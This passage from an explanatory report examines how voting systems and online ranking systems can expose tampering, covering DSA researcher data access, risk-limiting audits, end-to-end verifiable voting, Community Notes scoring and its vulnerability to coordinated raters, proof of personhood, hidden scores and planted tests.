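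The Commission has enforced the rule on public data more firmly. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. X granted no applications in the first five months after the rule took effect, and its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. Three employees assessed applications part-time. The access X did grant was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

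The Commission also decided that X could not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, which means collecting public pages automatically with software. This gives outside auditors some legal protection, but only for publicly accessible data, which does not clearly include a personalised feed that only one account can see. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a compliance plan.

In October 2025 the European Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over researchers' access to data. It accepted binding commitments from Meta on 30 November 2026, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes changes only to how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved.

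### Access elsewhere

Researchers outside the EU generally have weaker rights to platform data. In the United States, senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither bill passed. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to give researchers access, but does not grant access by itself.

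Without a legal right to data, researchers depend on what platforms allow, and platforms have become more restrictive. Goanta and Iamnitchi mention that X charges high prices for data and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. Researchers who collect data independently can also face legal threats, as the research group AlgorithmWatch did from Facebook in 2021, while volunteers were donating their Instagram feeds to it.

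The Commission's decision on X confirms that researchers outside the EU can use the European law to request public data, as long as their research helps explain risks in the EU. An American researcher could therefore ask for posts about elections around the world to learn how someone might target a European one. A study limited to false votes in American polls would probably not qualify.

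## Voting and ranking systems built to expose tampering

Some systems rely less on voters choosing to check their printouts or researchers choosing to audit feeds, because officials or software routinely check for tampering. The most developed examples are in elections, and they start from a record that the counting software cannot change.

### Software independence

A voting system is software independent if an undetected change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may fail unnoticed, as long as other evidence can reveal the failure later.

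A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots passes this test because people can count the same paper by hand. Touch-screen machines that store votes only in memory fail, since a recount would repeat whatever the software had stored. *No Simple Answers* (Adler, 2022) reports that in 2006, 42.4% of US voters lived in counties where everyone used machines that record votes directly in memory. The expected figure for 2022 was 8%. The current voluntary federal guidelines require software independence for certification.

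The definition does not say who must be able to detect the change. Ballot-marking devices generally qualify because a voter can read the printout, even though a voter who finds a misprint cannot prove it. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Appel and Stark (2020) therefore call the property essential but too weak. Some devices do not qualify because they pass the ballot back under the printer after the voter has checked it, so malicious software could add votes.

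### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots reveal a miscount only if somebody examines them, and counting every ballot by hand is slow. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the sample never provides that evidence, they count all the ballots, and that count replaces the reported result.

The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. A result that passes the audit is usually less than 5% likely to be wrong, because most reported results are right to begin with.

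Officials first list the ballot containers and the number of ballots in each in a ballot manifest. They then generate a random seed, a number that published software uses to select the ballots to pull. If they generate the seed in public after committing to the reported count, nobody can know in advance which ballots won't be inspected. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) adds that observers must be able to see every ballot the auditors examine.

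The simplest method is ballot polling, in which auditors read the drawn ballots without comparing them to machine records. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, set out the rule for BRAVO, then the main polling audit in use. If the winner reportedly received a share *p* of a two-candidate vote, and *k* of the *n* drawn ballots are for that winner, the audit stops when:

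*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) / (1/2)^*n* ≥ 1/*α*

Here *α* is the risk limit. The left side measures how much better the reported result explains the sample than a tie does. A tie is the hardest wrong outcome to distinguish from a narrow win.

Suppose the reported result is 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 points. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser, and stop when the score reaches 20. If 55% of the drawn ballots are for the winner, this takes about 600 ballots. With a one-point margin, the multipliers are 1.01 and 0.99, and the audit takes about 60,000 ballots.

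*DiffSum* (Rivest, 2015) gives a shortcut for the expected number of ballots, 2 ln(1/*α*)/*m*², where *m* is the margin. It produces the same two figures. Cutting the margin to a tenth requires a hundred times as many ballots, and the size of the electorate hardly matters.

An audit can take much longer if the sample is unlucky. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, calculated how many ballots officials would have to draw for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Even with Minerva, a more efficient rule from Zagórski and colleagues, officials would need about 89,000 ballots for a one-point margin and 354,000 for a half-point margin, which is as many as voters cast in an average congressional district.

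### Comparing ballots with machine records

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. The scanner records how it read each ballot, and anyone can add up these records to check that they match the reported total. Auditors then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

Checking a random sample of ballots against their records can expose a wrong outcome because a wrong outcome requires many wrong records. Switching one vote changes the margin by two votes, so if the reported winner leads by 1% but actually lost or tied, at least 0.5% of the records must be wrong. The chance of drawing *n* ballots without finding an error is then at most 0.995^*n*, which falls below 5% at 598 ballots.

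| Reported margin | Polling, typical number of ballots | Comparison, if auditors find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 59 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 598 |

Accidental scanning errors make real audits somewhat longer. When Fuller and colleagues simulated a comparison audit of Connecticut with a few such errors, confirming a result with a one-point margin required checking about 1,000 ballots. Verified Voting points out that a comparison audit, unlike a ballot-polling audit, also identifies the ballots that the machine misread.

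Finding a particular paper ballot to check may mean searching through a whole box, because scanners at polling places drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect secrecy. Some officials instead count whole boxes and compare the totals. Georgia did this for the 2024 presidential race, which had a margin of 2.2 points, and examined 753,651 ballots.

Stark (2023) proposes ONEAudit, a method that lets auditors sample individual ballots even where the machine reports only group totals. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and he estimates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

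Fuller and colleagues suggest that auditors draw a ballot first, then use the serial number the scanner printed on it to look up its record. This would let malicious software print the same number on several ballots. Some machine records would then match no paper, and auditors who start from the paper would never see them. The auditors must therefore draw enough ballots to find repeated numbers. For a one-point margin in Connecticut, that means about 40,000 ballots, 55% fewer than a ballot-polling audit would need.

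Making the manifest can take more work than the audit itself. Fuller and colleagues estimate that counting California's ballots by hand to make one would take nearly 14,000 hours. Copying the number of ballots in each box from the voting machines would be quicker, but the audit would then depend on the machines' software again.

In one small example, one box has 49 ballots, all for W, and another has 51, all for L. If the machine reports the sizes as 51 and 49, auditors who draw from each box in proportion to its reported size will pick ballots for W 51% of the time. The audit will tend to support W, who lost.

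One proposed audit method is to weigh or measure the ballots in every box and count only a random sample of boxes exactly. In a California election with a three-point margin, officials could count about 21,000 ballots instead of 16 million and finish the whole audit in about 32 hours.

Officials must also convince the losing side, and Adler notes that a small sample may not reassure voters. Rivest proposes a stopping rule that an observer can check with a pocket calculator. If the sample has *a* votes for the winner and *b* for the loser, the audit stops when (*a* − *b*)² exceeds *c* × (*a* + *b*), where *c* is a number fixed in advance. In simulations of an election with 50,000 votes and a 20-point margin, the rule required an average of 157 ballots, compared with 119 for BRAVO. The error rates for Rivest's rule come from simulations rather than a proof.

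### When the paper is already wrong

A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner against the paper ballots. If ballot-marking devices printed enough wrong votes to change the winner and people cast those ballots, the audit will confirm the wrong winner.

Suppose 100,000 people vote, 50,250 for A and 49,750 for B. Malicious software switches 600 printed votes from A to B, and voters notice and replace 40 of them, about the rate in the Ann Arbor experiment. The ballot box then holds 49,690 votes for A and 50,310 for B. The scanner reads every ballot correctly, so a comparison audit will find no errors, and B will also win a full hand count.

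If someone swaps paper ballots after the scanner has counted them correctly, an audit may lead to a full hand count that replaces the right winner with the wrong one. Appel and Stark call an audit based on untrustworthy paper "security theater".

Officials therefore need a compliance audit as well, to check whether the paper ballots can be trusted. Bernhard and colleagues write in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that this audit includes checks of the number of ballots, the lists of people who voted, the physical security of the ballots and the logs of who handled them. These checks can reveal missing or extra ballots, but not a ballot that a machine misprinted and the voter accepted.

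Hand-marked ballots avoid that gap because voters mark them without using software. They can also be very clear. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, officials could interpret all but about one vote in 10,000, according to Appel and Stark. But a paper audit cannot restore the votes of people who left without voting because the machines had stopped working.

### End-to-end verifiable voting

The public board described earlier lists every voter's name and vote, so anyone can check the count, but the ballot is no longer secret. End-to-end verifiable systems publish encrypted votes instead. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) distinguishes individual verifiability, which lets a voter check that the authority collected her ballot, from universal verifiability, which lets anyone check that the outcome matches the collected ballots.

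In a typical system, the voter chooses a candidate, and the machine encrypts the choice and prints a receipt with a code for the encrypted vote. The receipt must not reveal the choice, or the voter could use it to prove to a buyer how she voted. Because the code hides her choice, she also cannot tell from it whether the machine encrypted the right candidate.

*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) describes a common solution, the Benaloh challenge. After the machine prints a receipt, the voter either casts the vote or challenges it. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal the keys, and she can use other software to check which candidate it encrypted. The system then cancels that vote, and she starts again. The machine must commit to an encrypted vote before the voter decides whether to challenge it, so it cannot alter only the votes that people cast.

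Challenging a small share of votes can be enough to catch tampering. If software encrypts 268 votes wrongly and voters challenge a random 1% of all votes, the chance that they challenge at least one wrong vote is 1 − 0.99^268, or about 93%. A challenged vote does not count, so a witness can watch the voter make it and confirm what she touched. Wallach traces his live audits of ballot-marking devices to the same idea.

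*Audit-or-Cast* (2026) presents a scheme in which each honest audit has a one-in-two chance of catching a cheating tallier (one of the parties that process the votes). With ten independent audits, the cheating tallier's chance of escaping detection would be less than 1 in 1,000.

After voting closes, the authority posts all the encrypted votes. Each voter can look for her own code, and anyone can check a mathematical proof that the announced total is correct for the posted votes. If the authority dropped 250 votes and a random 5% of voters looked for their codes, about a dozen would find them missing. If their receipts carry the authority's digital signature, those voters can prove that their votes were dropped.

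The authority could still add votes for people who did not vote, so observers also need a list of who voted. The protection also depends on voters using it. In the studies of ballot-marking devices, many people did not understand why they had a printout, and a challenge is harder to understand.

Voting from home adds a risk, because malicious software on a phone can encrypt a different choice from the one on the screen. In 2020, Appel and Stark judged that end-to-end systems without paper were not mature enough for public elections. Most voters cannot assess a cryptographic proof and must trust experts who can, so *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* proposes a scheme without cryptography.

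### How Community Notes scores a note

A star rating or a "like" exists only in the operator's database, with no paper record or receipt, so outsiders cannot recount it. X's Community Notes is a partial exception, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. A note also needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, not just from one side.

*Needs More Ratings* explains the main scoring model. Each rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. The software looks for numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

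predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings. If people with one viewpoint like a note and people with the other dislike it, the software attributes the difference to viewpoint. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet several other conditions.

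In a hypothetical example, two notes have 20 ratings each. Each rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and the overall average plus the rater's generosity is 0.2 for everyone.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 | 18, all "helpful" | 10, of whom 8 "helpful" |
| Raters at −1 | 2, neither "helpful" | 10, of whom 8 "helpful" |
| Share of "helpful" ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
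| Helpfulness before adjustment | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness after adjustment | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Note A has more "helpful" ratings but fails because the model attributes much of its support to raters' viewpoints. The adjustment in the last row lowers scores that rest on few ratings, roughly as if each note started with nine neutral raters who gave it no credit. With only ten ratings in the same proportions, note B would score 0.32 and would not yet pass. The example simplifies how the software fits the viewpoints, so real scores would differ somewhat.

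These requirements make Community Notes slow. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. *Needs More Ratings* examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the model's other main conditions and found that about a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had, though many never receive them.

Publishing the data and code helps outsiders detect a change to the rule, but only if the comparison is exact. The paper's own version of the main model, which leaves out some of X's filters, approved only 59.7% of the notes published under the main model. A mismatch of that kind is not evidence of tampering, and even a perfect match would not show that the ratings came from separate, honest people.

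### Coordinated raters and publication by precedent

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the Community Notes scoring system on more than 15,000 simulated datasets in which the researchers knew which notes were truly helpful. Coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving others largely unaffected. *Needs More Ratings* cites this work as showing that 5–20% of raters can suppress chosen notes by acting together.

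Targeted suppression is hard for readers to notice because the system still publishes other notes and nothing on the page shows that one is missing. The simulations assume that one number can describe a person's viewpoint, as X's model does. Real opinions are more complicated, so the results show a weakness in the scoring method rather than how often anyone exploits it.

A single note may be much easier to suppress than one would expect from those percentages. *Needs More Ratings* simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones by accounts with an established rating history. It also tested a new way of publishing notes.

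| Coordinated accounts, at most | Published notes suppressed: X's main model | Published notes suppressed: with precedent rule | Pending notes promoted: X's main model | Pending notes promoted: with precedent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 78.7% | 18.3% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 66.5% | 69.3% |

A handful of accounts can matter because a typical published note has only about 57 ratings. Five accounts make up about 9% of its raters, even though they are a negligible share of everyone on Community Notes. The attack figures come from the same imperfect copy of X's model, so they show the pattern more reliably than the exact rates.

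The precedent rule would compare notes' ratings on eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. To be published, a new note would need ratings at least as strong on every measure as those of five notes that X had already published, and no rejected note could have ratings at least as strong as the new note's on every measure. The new note would also have to still qualify after the software added one imaginary hostile rating.

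In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 35,945 that X had not. When both systems published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. X sometimes asks randomly chosen people to rate notes, and 85.8% of their ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published.

Each decision under this rule comes with five named precedents that an outsider can check. The table shows that the rule makes suppression harder but promotion easier. A stricter version, which also discounts one supporting rating, lowers the figure for promotion by five accounts from 17.7% to 11.9%, but adds only 19,927 notes.

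The replay used a fixed set of precedents. If X kept adding new ones, a weak note that passed because of false ratings could lower the standard for later notes. Detectors that learn from rating histories that contain false ratings have the same problem.

### One person, one account

An operator could try to prevent false votes by requiring proof of personhood, which is evidence that each account belongs to a different human. This is harder than showing that a human is present, because one person with five accounts can pass a test for humans five times. The system must also detect that the accounts belong to the same person.

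That is where the privacy risk arises. A government document can prevent duplicates, but it links a legal identity to an account, and a leak could expose how someone voted or what they wrote. World ID, a commercial scheme, scans a person's iris to check that they have not enrolled before. Cryptography can keep the site from learning who the person is, but people must still trust whoever performs the scan. People who lack documents or are unwilling to be scanned may lose their vote.

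Reddit introduced a narrower check on 25 March 2026. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks for proof that an account holder is human only when the account's activity or technical signals, such as its posting speed, suggest a bot. The account holder can respond with a passkey (a login stored on a device), Face ID or World ID, or with a government document where the law requires one.

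The check therefore cannot catch a bot that Reddit's detectors miss. If the detectors flagged 40% of bots and verification stopped 90% of those, the check would stop 36% of all bots. It may mainly benefit real people. In the earlier example of a site with a million accounts, the detector flagged 19,800 real users along with 9,500 bots. If those users can prove they are human, the site can investigate a larger number of suspicious accounts without deleting honest votes.

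A passkey or a face scan on a phone does not show that the phone's owner has only one account. Novaknown argues that the Zurich team's accounts would have passed such checks, because a researcher controlled each one and Reddit allows people to write with AI. This is plausible but untested.

Even a perfect check at enrolment does not show who uses the account later, because a real person can verify an account and then rent it to someone who runs an AI agent. Novaknown found a seller that was charging two cents for a Reddit upvote in November 2026, or 60 cents for 30 votes. If every vote needed a different verified person and each charged $10, 30 votes would cost $300. That price would deter a small business promoting a product far more than a government trying to influence an election.

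### Hidden and delayed scores

False votes do much of their damage by attracting real ones, and an operator can prevent this by hiding the score while people vote. Reddit lets a forum's moderators hide comment scores for a limited period, and most elections keep the count secret until the polls close.

The earlier post had ten real votes and ten false ones. If the site hides its score until it has 200 real votes, the false share will have fallen to about 5% when readers first see the score. The site must also stop using the hidden score to order the page. Otherwise the post could still rise to the top, where more people would see it and might guess why it was there.

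Hiding the score does not remove false votes, so 30 added votes would still decide a tied poll. Readers also can't use the score to choose what to read while it is hidden, which is often when a post is newest and they need that help most.

Hiding vote totals can also make tampering harder to detect. Outsiders cannot see a sudden jump in a hidden total, and such jumps alerted the owners of the Russian Telegram channels. An operator could let outsiders look for jumps later by publishing a timed history of the votes after the score appears. The delay would still make it harder for attackers to learn which of their votes had counted.

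### Planted tests

Operators rarely know how much manipulation they miss. They can estimate it by making some alterations themselves, keeping a sealed list of them, and seeing how many their staff, software or users report. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

If an operator plants 200 alterations and its staff catch 120, their detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The operator could also measure the false alarm rate by mixing untouched cases in with the tests. If the staff also caught 300 real alterations in the same period, the operator could roughly estimate that 500 took place and 200 went undetected.

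This estimate holds only if real manipulation is about as hard to detect as the manipulation planted for the test. Cheap votes bought for a test may be much easier to detect than a capable agent's votes.

Wallach's live audits, described earlier, use planted votes to check whether a voting machine alters votes. Officials must run them during voting, because malicious software could check the machine's clock and record votes correctly until voting began. Adler compares this with Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and turned on their pollution controls.

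Malicious software could also run normally until someone enters a secret signal, such as an obscure write-in name, so ordinary tests would find nothing. The attacker would need accomplices to enter the name on machines during the election, and any of them might reveal the attack.

Online tests can distort real results, unlike tests of voting machines. Auditors keep their test ballots out of the ballot box, but a false vote on a live post may attract real votes that nobody can later separate out. An operator can avoid this by planting false votes in a copy of the data or removing them before the score appears. Either method protects users, but it tests only the staff and software because users never see the altered result.

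### What each design covers

| Design | Altered record of a choice | False or missing votes | Altered count or rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ballots with a risk-limiting audit | Detects changes after the voter marks or checks the paper, but misses misprints that voters accept | Needs a compliance audit as well | Very likely to correct a wrong winner | Hand checking, especially in close contests |
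| End-to-end verifiable voting | Detects changes if enough voters challenge | Detects missing votes if voters look for them; needs a voter list to expose added ones | Anyone can check the total | Hard to understand, and depends on voters' effort |
| Community Notes | Not designed to detect this | Resists one-sided support, but not coordinated raters | Outsiders can rerun the published code | Slow, and publishes few notes |
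| Proof of personhood | No protection | Limits duplicate accounts, but not rented ones | No protection | Privacy, and exclusion of some people |
| Hidden or delayed scores | No protection | Limits herding, but leaves false votes in the total | No protection | Less information for readers and outside observers |
| Planted tests | Measure detection of the changes they imitate | Measure detection of the changes they imitate | Measure detection of the changes they imitate | Staff time, and possible harm to live results |
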